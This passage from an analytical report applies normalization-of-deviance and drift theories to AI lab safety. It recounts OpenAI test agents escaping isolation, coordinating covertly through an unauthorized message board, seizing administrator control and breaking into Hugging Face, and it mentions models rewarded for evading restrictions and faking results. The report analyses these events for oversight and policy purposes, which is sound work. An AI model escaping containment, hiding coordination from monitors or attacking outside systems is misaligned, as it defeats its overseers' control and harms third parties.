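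The second is the change to the AI research threshold. A model came close enough to the limit that Anthropic found it hard to judge whether the model had crossed it, and the company then replaced the limit with a higher one. An outsider could call this normalization of deviance, while Anthropic could say it had learned that automating entry-level work was a poor sign of runaway progress. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what evidence Anthropic had in February that automating entry-level work was less dangerous than it had thought in 2025.

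OpenAI's new monitoring rules are consistent with learning. The company tightened its rules after an incident exposed a gap, even though the change takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The remaining two changes, on persuasion and the Trust's powers, followed no clear event, so the test does not apply to them.

Three cases fit pressure, two doubtful ones fit normalization, one fits learning, and two are unclassified. The cases come from six documents by two companies, which is too few to support a general conclusion, and reclassifying one doubtful case would change the ranking.

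Adding companies would help only if researchers fixed their rules for matching events before looking at the dates, because rivals launch models so often that almost any revision will follow a launch. The six looser changes come from four documents. If three rivals each launch a model every eight weeks, as in the example, the chance of a launch in a given fortnight is 58 percent. All four documents would then appear within a fortnight after a launch about 11 percent of the time by chance (0.58^4).

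The test can also miss pressure that isn't tied to a dated event. OpenAI's rival clause and Anthropic's February rewrite both covered actions a competitor might take later. Rasmussen described pressure as constant, so a company could loosen its rules when little was happening because its managers expected a difficult year ahead.

### Delays that no policy required

A delay in late 2026 gives some support to Anthropic's claim that it can pause without a binding promise. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had postponed its newest model and limited its own employees' use of it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the filters against misuse were not yet good enough for a model that capable, and that the delay could get longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company also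 plans to try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He argues that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and now wants legislation that would slow the whole industry.

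The delay came when counterpressure was unusually strong. Models from several companies had escaped their test environments over the summer, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been Anthropic's closest allies. A voluntary delay under those conditions is weak evidence of what the company would do after a year without such incidents or criticism and with a rival close behind.

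Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors evidently did not consider the loss of six weeks serious, which makes short delays look less damaging than the argument for dropping the pause commitment implies. Investors might react differently to a pause with no end date.

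## OpenAI's missed warnings before the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had at least three warnings in the seven weeks before the break-in. OpenAI later published the dates of the warnings and its responses, so outsiders can follow its decisions almost day by day.

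The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability. Safety therefore depended on isolation, and each agent was supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet.

### The sequence of decisions

The account in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, starts in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. Agents left each other notes there that they were not supposed to exchange. The team also saw agents reach the internet, which they should not have been able to do.

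On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking test and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal software service. Responders opened a security incident the next day and discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. The break-in at Hugging Face followed on 11–13 July.

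Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found the agents, and the next day they linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

The table sets these events against the five steps of Vaughan's cycle.

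| Step | Late May | 27 June | 5 July | 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Agents' messages and forbidden internet access | Scanning inside the research network | Outage of an internal service | Unusual use of credentials |
| Acknowledgement | None reported | Responders investigated | Responders opened a security incident | Responders investigated |
| Review | None reported | Traced to the hacking test and a message board | Agents had administrator control | Linked to Hugging Face the next day |
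| Acceptance | None reported | Advice that the test need not stop | Approval to restart after repairs | None |
| Did work go on? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 7 July | No, staff began stopping the tests within six hours |

The decision of 27 June comes closest to Vaughan's cycle, because people noticed an anomaly, found an explanation and let the work continue. But when NASA accepted an anomaly, it recorded its reasons and a limit that later reviewers could cite. OpenAI has given no reason for the on-call staff's advice, and there is no evidence that anyone relied on it in July. The staff may have thought that a hacking test would naturally set off alarms about hacking.

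On 5 July the responders treated the takeover as a fault rather than accepting it as normal. They repaired it and reported the underlying flaw to the software's maker. Their mistake was to close the routes the agents had used without working out why so many agents were looking for routes. NASA made a similar mistake when it strengthened the leak check on a joint whose design was the real problem.

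Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI paused its tests on 5 July, and the agents found another way out within about a day of the restart. A pause would have helped only if the company had used it to find out what the agents were doing together.

### Who knew about the message board

OpenAI says the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it eight days earlier. This is structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense, because the information never reached the people deciding whether to restart.

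*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides some outside evidence on what staff knew. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. Several researchers told them that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May.

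That statement could mean that the researchers knew about the habit in May and had come to regard it as an ordinary quirk, which would support Vaughan's account. It could also mean that they learned about it from the investigation, which was already under way when they spoke. Wijk and colleagues could not determine which was true because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the agreed scope of their work.

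They did find that some evidence was available early. At their request, OpenAI gave them the record of the first agent believed to have gained administrator control, on June 26. In its written reasoning, that agent described finding a bulletin board that other agents were using to help one another. OpenAI's logs therefore contained a plain description of the board nine days before the July 5 response.

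| Group | The message board | The administrator takeover | Complaints about weak monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, late May | Knew | Had not happened yet | Unclear |
| On-call responders, 27 June | Knew | Not reported | Unclear |
| Leaders of the July 5 response | Did not know | Knew | Unclear |
| Executives who received employees' emails | Unclear | Unclear | Knew |

This pattern makes a chain of precedents unlikely. At NASA, much the same group of engineers examined the boosters after every flight, so what they accepted after one flight could become the standard for the next. At OpenAI, different people handled each signal, and those in charge in July did not know about the most important earlier one. They could not have used the harmless weeks of May and June as proof that message boards were safe.

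Structural secrecy at NASA kept outsiders from correcting a belief the engineers already held, whereas at OpenAI it seems to have kept anyone from forming a complete picture of the situation.

### The employees' emails

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives a different warning much earlier, months before the break-in. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

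The two employees said the company added no security measures in response, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article. Employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety and took every report and concern seriously. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, also reports that he said OpenAI has internal channels for raising concerns, acts promptly when outside researchers report flaws, and had slowed some of its AI development. Pusateri acknowledged that the company needed to improve its safety work faster. In these statements, he did not address what the executives wrote to the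 two employees.

The reporters saw the messages, which makes this better evidence than an anonymous recollection. But the public has only a paraphrase of the executives' answer, and the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees.

The timing supports Rasmussen's explanation over normalization of deviance. The message board was first reported seen less than seven weeks before the break-in, so emails sent "months before" the break-in probably predate that sighting. If so, the executives were deciding whether a precaution was worth a delay, not reinterpreting an anomaly. They gave the schedule as the reason for their decision.

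The employees' complaint also matches a gap that OpenAI later admitted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already had automated monitors that read what models write while they reason. It ran them on many training runs and on most use of coding agents by its staff, but not on the tests that led to the break-in.

OpenAI had a sound reason to switch off safeguards that block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. That reason does not apply to monitors that only observe. Leaving the monitors off saved computing power. No published source gives this as the reason, but Rasmussen expected people to make small savings like this when skipping a precaution has no visible consequence.

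### A model that was not for release

A launch date cannot have been the direct reason for hurrying tests of the main model in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. In its first disclosure, OpenAI described the research model as "pre-release", but a week later it clarified that it had never intended to release the model.

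A weaker form of the pressure explanation is still possible. OpenAI used the same system to test research models and models intended for customers. If executives had agreed in the spring to monitor all tests, the monitoring would probably have covered the research model too. A research model can also matter to later products, for example by generating training data for them. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether this one would have done so.

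There is also no direct evidence that the schedule influenced the people who let the test continue on 27 June or restarted it on 7 July. The restart looks hasty because it came two days after the discovery of an administrator-level takeover, but OpenAI has not explained who weighed the delay or how. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. NASA's records of how its engineers argued allowed Vaughan to reject her own first explanation of *Challenger*, so this omission is a serious gap for anyone comparing the two accounts.

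### Six weeks and three signals

Only about six weeks passed between the sightings in late May and the restart on 7 July. NASA's three clear rounds of accepting O-ring damage began in February 1984, and the third continued more than a year later. Six weeks seems too short for a group to develop a shared belief that unauthorized messages are harmless, especially when the signals went to different people.

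However, calendar time may be a poor measure, because an AI company can run thousands of tests in a week. The relevant culture may also have been much older than the message board. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in the autumn after three and a half years, argued that the company had always worked by trial and error, looking for problems after they appeared and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

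A company with that outlook would find it natural to patch a service on 5 July and carry on. Robinson's description resembles Vaughan's culture of production. But the description is the judgment of one person who had just resigned, and it concerns the company's general approach rather than these decisions.

OpenAI's staff were also used to seeing models cheat. The company describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem that affects all current leading models, and it had fixed the vast majority of the cases it had found. People who see such cases every week could easily treat a message board as another one. If so, staff had normalized cheating in general, and they would have accepted the new behaviour as a familiar kind of cheating without specifically deciding to tolerate it.

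The advice of 27 June may just as well have been an ordinary mistake. An on-call team that handled 300 alerts a month and wrongly dismissed 1 percent of them would make about three such errors every month, even if its standards never changed. One dismissed alert therefore can't show drift. A researcher would also need to know how staff had handled similar alerts a year earlier, and whether they would have stopped the test then.

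The three signals are more troubling together because each gave OpenAI a separate chance to understand the problem. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have". In the post, it also listed weaknesses in escalation among the causes. A failure to pass on warnings describes the events of May to July better than a gradual acceptance of danger does. The earlier decision to leave the tests unmonitored looks more like migration under pressure.

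A harsher reading is that the executives understood the risk and chose to take it. Perrow's criticism of Vaughan would then apply here too, since people with a schedule to keep would have overruled people with a safety concern. The emails partly support this reading. The executives knew that two employees considered the monitoring inadequate, but nobody has shown that the executives expected agents to escape and attack another company.

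### Whether the models had crossed OpenAI's own threshold

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that after the disclosure, some AI safety experts argued that OpenAI's models must now have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. If they are right, the safeguards for that level would cover the research model even though the company had no plans to sell it, because they also apply during development.

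OpenAI's own statements partly supported the experts. The framework reserves the top level for unprecedented kinds of danger, and OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". The company's technical report described the agents as able to attack well-defended systems without human direction.

The attack was unprecedented, but that does not conclusively prove that the model's abilities were. Hundreds of agents worked on the attack for days, using passwords and keys that people had left exposed online. The scale of the effort and other people's carelessness may have made up for the model's limits. Even that would not be very reassuring, because a company that can launch tens of thousands of agents has to consider what they can do together.

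On 28 July OpenAI promised to consider the incident under its framework after the investigation finished. It later gave Astra a Critical rating, but did not give the research model that rating in its August post on the incident. OpenAI had already stopped all training and use of that model on 25 July, so a formal rating would have changed little in practice.

The rating would have made more difference before the break-in. By 5 July OpenAI had evidence that agents could find a previously unknown flaw and use it to take over an internal system. Security responders treated this as a software fault, but it was also evidence of the models' capabilities, which a separate body, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses. If the group had examined the takeover before tests resumed, it might have asked whether the isolation was still strong enough. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't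 fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

### "Rogue" agents and human decisions

News coverage often presented the agents as responsible. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes a headline in which OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own". OpenAI wrote about dangerous actions "that no human directed". The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's announcement was mainly public relations and secondarily an admission of fault.

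Critics can accept that no human directed the attack and still object that an account of "rogue" agents leaves out the choices people made and their reasons for making them. People at OpenAI decided which tests to monitor, let one continue on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July. Someone also chose the tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

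Management failures explain only part of the incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will solve this. OpenAI's investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. Better decisions in June would not have removed the models' tendency to do this.

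OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that management choices mattered a good deal. The estimate is optimistic because the company had improved the monitor after the incident, specifically to recognize this kind of behaviour, and because an alert is useful only if someone acts on it, which the staff had not done on 27 June.

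### Delays, pauses and departures

OpenAI reacted strongly once it understood what had happened. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and within days it shut down the research model and stopped work on models derived from it. The August training pauses and the slowdown of Astra followed. At the end of September, 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and would not release a version called GPT-6.1 Astra.

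Cook and Rasmussen's model predicts this kind of response to a painful accident. The pauses also show that OpenAI was able to delay when it considered the danger serious enough. That makes the executives' earlier answer harder to defend as necessary, although the company knew much more in August than in the spring.

The break-in was only one reason for the delays. OpenAI attributed its new safeguards partly to Astra's abilities, which might have forced a slowdown anyway. The company also faced pressure from state governments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

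Later events raised doubts about whether warnings would be passed on more easily in future. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, an account they dispute. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the break-in, one as METR's technical contact. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

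Their letter is also evidence about the months before the break-in, because they recalled that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week of the dismissals. If that is right, fear does not explain why the people in charge in July had not been told about the sightings in May. More likely, nobody had made clear who needed to know. But the two employees' emails show that freedom to raise a concern does not ensure that anyone will act on it.

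### Similar incidents at other companies

In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. 杨 reports that Google made a similar disclosure and that in all these cases agents had attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

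Several companies are unlikely to have developed the same mistaken belief independently within a few months. A shared cause is more plausible, and competition is one candidate. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reported that researchers think the leading companies are too focused on racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind. This is the pressure we would look for under Rasmussen's account.

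The companies also use similar training methods, and their models became much better at hacking at about the same time, so agents might have escaped from several laboratories even if no laboratory had been in a hurry. To separate the effect of haste from that of hacking ability, researchers would need to compare companies with equally capable models but different testing schedules, and nobody has published such a comparison.

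Vaughan's account is hard to apply when a company did not know its agents had escaped, because the company then had no anomaly to accept. The account could still apply to the industry as a whole. If every developer tests hacking ability with safeguards off and relies on isolation, each can regard the practice as normal because its rivals do the same.

OpenAI's announcement gave other companies a reason to search their own records, so some of the incidents may have been older than the timing of the disclosures suggests. Even if the incidents shared a cause, the companies may not be equally responsible. 杨 reports that OpenAI had the most incidents that companies themselves considered worrying. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, attributed the company's record partly to poor security and careless training, but did not think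 its rivals were much better.

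## Whether the two accounts call for different remedies

OpenAI could have made the July break-in less likely by keeping a shared log of alerts or by setting a later release date. The people who restarted the tests might have learned about the agents' message board from a shared log, though executives would have had no more time before a release. If the release date had been later, executives might have paid for closer monitoring, but the people who restarted the tests would still not have known about the message board.

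If people have reasoned their way into accepting a danger, someone has to interrupt that reasoning, whereas a shortage of time or money requires someone to change the consequences they face for a delay.

### Interrupting reinterpretation

In Vaughan's cycle, people decide what a result means after they have seen it, and they compare it with whatever they accepted last time. An organization can change both habits by writing down before a test which result would stop the work, and by continuing to compare new results with its original standard. The table applies these and related remedies to the O-rings.

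| Remedy | What it would have changed at NASA | How launch pressure could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A stopping rule fixed in advance | Gas leaking past a primary ring would have grounded the shuttle | Managers waive the rule, as they waived the launch constraint |
| Comparison with the original standard | Any burned ring would have stayed a departure from the design | Managers admit the departure and fly anyway |
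| A cumulative record of anomalies | Engineers would have seen damaged and undamaged flights side by side | Nobody has time to compile or read it |
| Reviewers from outside the work group | People without years of safe returns behind them would have judged the soot | They get a one-page summary shortly before launch |
| Standing for dissent | Leon Ray's memos would have required an answer | Managers answer the memos and keep the design |

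A cumulative record matters most when different people handle each warning, as they did at OpenAI. Suppose a fault normally turns up in 5 percent of tests, and six reviewers each find two faults in separate sets of ten tests. Chance would produce two or more faults in ten tests about 9 percent of the time, so no single reviewer has much reason to worry. Together they have found 12 faults in 60 tests, which would happen by chance less than one time in 20,000.

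A standard fixed in advance may be wrong, so an organization needs some way to relax a rule that proves too strict. Preferably, it would do this when no result is waiting to be judged under the rule, and on evidence that could have supported keeping it. Anthropic raised its threshold for AI research two weeks after finding it hard to say whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the old one. A rule against changing a threshold while a result is in doubt would have forced the company to decide first whether the model had crossed it.

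### Changing the cost of delay

Remedies for pressure reduce the burden of being careful or increase the penalties for carelessness. They can work without changing anyone's beliefs about the hazard, though mistaken beliefs can still make them less effective.

| Remedy | How it eases the pressure | How a mistaken belief could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| More time and money | A thorough test displaces less of the other work | Staff think the danger is settled and spend the extra time elsewhere |
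| Rules that bind rivals equally | A careful company no longer falls behind | The people who write the rules share the industry's belief |
| Liability | Harm to outsiders becomes a cost to the company | Managers think an accident is almost impossible and ignore the cost |
| A power to stop work, held by people without release targets | The person deciding loses nothing by waiting | That person sees no reason to use it |

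Rules that bind rivals matter because a company that promises to be careful on its own may lose a lot. In the race experiment with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a single unsafe move against a player who always played safe raised the expected score by about 75 percent. An enforced rule would have removed that incentive for both players.

Liability works less well for very large harms. Suppose skipping a test saves a company $10 million and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident costing $20 billion. The added expected harm is $20 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would run the test. But if the company could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss would be $5 million, and it would save money on average by skipping the test. Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap if insurers would cover such a loss and could judge the risk.

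### Rasmussen's own advice

Rasmussen recommended finding the boundaries of safe operation, making them visible to the people doing the work and letting those people learn to cope near them. He did not expect organizations to stop drift by correcting each departure from the rules. A ferry company could make a boundary visible by showing the captain whether the bow doors were shut. It could help crews learn to cope by having them practise what to do when they discovered an open door after leaving the berth.

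Rasmussen distrusted the more obvious remedy of a wider safety margin because people adapt to the extra room. He gave radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. Their safety then depends on how easily they can recover from a mistake, and equipment meant to make them safer can leave them worse off if it also makes the loss of control more sudden. For example, an AI company that adds a second layer of isolation may feel free to run more dangerous tests behind it, and may have less warning when both layers fail.

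A safety campaign has a different weakness, which is that it works only while it continues. In the example of an organization drifting toward its boundary, doubling the counterpressure doubled the average time before an accident, but most of that gain would disappear if the organization relaxed it after a year.

Making the boundary visible is harder for an AI company, because nobody knows exactly which abilities or failures would lead to a disaster. Rasmussen's advice on rare, unacceptable accidents is more useful here. Engineers cannot wait for enough nuclear meltdowns to measure their frequency, so they build several independent defences and check how often each one fails in normal operation. An AI company could stage escapes and measure how often its isolation, its monitors and its on-call staff each fail. Such drills would reveal a defence that budget cuts had weakened, and would test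 whether staff were right to believe it still worked.

Rasmussen also thought that modern regulation, which sets goals and leaves companies to work out the details, made a separate safety organization obsolete. Managers would weigh safety along with everything else in their ordinary decisions. He acknowledged public concern that such rules were too loose, and noted that governments had responded by requiring companies to document and disclose what they did. His argument depends on managers having both accurate information and the right priorities. It also seems to conflict with the accident record. NASA had a separate but weak safety organization after *Challenger*, and the agency's history suggests that weakening such a body is dangerous.

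### What NASA changed after Challenger

NASA's experience between the Challenger and Columbia accidents comes close to a test of the remedies. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces what NASA did with the Rogers Commission's recommendations.

| Recommendation in 1986 | What NASA did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the faulty joint and test it across all conditions | Redesigned the boosters before flying again in 1988 | The boosters did not cause the next accident |
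| Make project managers answer to the shuttle program rather than their own centers | Moved management of the program to headquarters | NASA moved it back to Houston in 1996 |
| Create a safety office with "direct authority" across the agency | Created the office without that authority | Each center kept safety staff who reported to its own director |
| Match the number of flights to the available resources | Stopped launching private satellites | The space station created new deadlines |

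The redesign seems to have helped. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of completing the next 87 missions would have been about 3 percent (0.96^87). But NASA had fixed a particular fault and left in place much of the process that had led people to accept it.

The shuttle program came under pressure again, this time from a new source. The program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over about a decade, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to cover cost overruns on the space station. The agency cut staff and contracted out some of the safety oversight. Managers also faced a fixed deadline, which the board called artificial, for delivering a station module called Node 2.

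NASA also regained its confidence. In September 2001 William Readdy, a senior official there, testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. He added that five-minute launch windows, which nobody would have attempted ten years earlier, were "now becoming routine".

Foam insulation had been falling off the shuttle's external tank since the early flights. The design rules did not allow debris to strike the orbiter, but the damage was usually minor, and engineers came to treat it as a repair job between missions. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers did not class the event as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required them to resolve it before the next launch. Two flights later, in January 2003, foam struck *Columbia*'s left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but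 managers did not obtain them. *Columbia* broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

The history of the foam closely follows Vaughan's cycle, since the shuttle kept surviving foam loss until managers treated this departure from the design as ordinary maintenance. But managers were also under schedule pressure to prefer the mild interpretation in October, because grounding the fleet would have endangered the launch date for Node 2.

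### The missing remedy

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board brought Vaughan into its investigation, and its report covers both causes. According to the report, NASA had returned to old habits before the accident, including too little concern about departures from expected performance, a silent safety program and schedule pressure. The board's summary of the organizational causes, quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, also lists years of tight resources and the practice of treating an experimental vehicle as operational.

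The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, blamed the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances". The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the shuttle could fly again, according to Graham Warwick in FlightGlobal. It had no confidence that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance", which agrees with Rasmussen's view of safety campaigns.

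The most important organizational recommendation was an independent engineering authority. It would control the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and have the sole power to grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with real authority 17 years earlier, but the office NASA created lacked that authority, so nobody outside the shuttle program could insist that the original rule about debris still applied.

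Vaughan thought that reforms also had to reach the people who set goals and budgets. Columbia Magazine quotes her view that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced". NASA's leaders, Congress and the White House determined the launch schedule and the size of the safety staff, not the engineers who accepted foam damage. If leaders change only the work group, its next members will face the same conditions and may learn the same habits.

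At NASA, redesigning the hardware and reassigning managers did not prevent a second version of the same process. NASA's experience cannot show whether an independent authority would have been enough by itself, since a later administration could have overruled it or cut its budget.

### Proposals to slow the whole industry

Some current AI proposals address pressure directly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, argues that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

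Tools like these would be little use if normalization were the main problem, because governments and companies would have no reason to slow down for a danger they had stopped noticing. The statement may also help counter normalization. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. An employee who worries about automated research now knows that many colleagues do too. But a general statement doesn't give anyone the standing to challenge a particular test result.

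Amodei's plan of November 2026 combines remedies of both kinds. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
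- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, possibly through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors.
- The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The last two parts mainly address pressure, because they apply to every company. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators mainly address reinterpretation. The power to block work could help with both, as long as the officials who hold it have not come to share the companies' beliefs.

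Anthropic's planned two-week wait, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended, shows why voluntary limits may be weak. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap to pressure from investors and the race between companies. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait. Anthropic used some of its recent delay for safety, moving staff to security work and fixing more than 18,000 security issues. This is evidence against the view that companies always spend extra time on something other than safety, though the number does not show how serious the issues were.

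If nothing went wrong during the first few waiting periods, people could treat that as proof that the next one could be shorter. A useful law would specify both how long the wait lasts and what evaluators must examine before it ends.

Amodei also thinks competition can push companies toward safety. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This does create counterpressure, but only as long as skilled people care about the practice and have several employers to choose from.

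### Audits and incident reports

Outside auditing mainly addresses reinterpretation and structural secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check companies' safety claims. These auditors would examine the whole organization, including models that only staff use and how managers make safety decisions. With that scope, they could have asked OpenAI why its monitors did not cover the hacking tests.

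The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them, and Brundage and colleagues consider this the best that current practice achieves. They recommend that the leading companies soon move to the second level, where auditors would have more access and rely less on company statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

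Auditors could get used to a company's practices, just as its staff do. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own criteria and would make findings expire when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. A finding about one model would then not automatically set a precedent for the next.

If pressure were the main problem, a company could choose a lenient auditor or release a model before the audit had finished. The paper proposes rules against shopping for auditors, other ways of paying them and a body to oversee them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, it could gain the kind of influence over it that shipowners had over classification societies.

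Incident reporting could turn scattered warnings into a cumulative record. Barkett and colleagues favour an anonymous, no-blame system modelled on the one in US aviation. California's law SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which the state can check. Laws in New York and Illinois have followed California's example. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 a first step and want the state to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

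Incident reports would miss much of the migration that Rasmussen described. A company that halves its testing time may have no incidents to report for years, and Dekker's mechanics did not report working conditions they considered normal. Regulators could fill this gap by also requiring companies to report routine figures, such as the hours testers had with each model and the share of internal work that monitors covered, even in years when nothing went wrong.

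### OpenAI's changes since August

OpenAI has adopted several remedies. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*, describes monitors that check models' actions and reasoning and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. The company also redesigned its networks so that an agent that takes over one service cannot reach the internet through that service alone, although it gave few details. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November the monitoring covered most uses of OpenAI's models, including all internal uses with tools.

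The monitoring is close to what Rasmussen advised, because staff can now see agents approaching a boundary that staff could not see before. But it takes a lot of computing power, so managers under pressure to save money will have a reason to reduce it once memories of July fade. Normalization is also a risk, because the staff who read the alerts may start dismissing them if most turn out to be harmless. The message board shows the harm a wrong dismissal can do.

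OpenAI has also started something like a cumulative record with *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which groups its findings by month. The company writes that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later understood that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Further investigation made this anomaly look more serious, which is the reverse of what happened with the O-rings. A public record makes it harder to go back quietly to the milder explanation, but OpenAI still chooses what to put in it.

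### Objections

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Amodei leads one of the few companies that could easily afford mandatory testing, so smaller rivals have reason to suspect his plan. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Exempting small developers would answer part of the objection, but only if their models were less dangerous.

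A shortage of independent experts makes capture more likely. The people who understand frontier models best tend to work for the companies that build them or to move there later. Since *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Neither move is evidence of impropriety, but moves like these are why Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who switch between auditing and industry.

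Antitrust law is a separate obstacle, because competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they supply, and an agreement to delay new models could look like that. Voluntary coordination carries the most legal risk. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI capability, but Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement. A law avoids most of the antitrust problem because each company obeys the same public rule without making a deal with its rivals. Lawmakers could also exempt safety talks from antitrust law, though companies might use them to discuss prices or launch dates.

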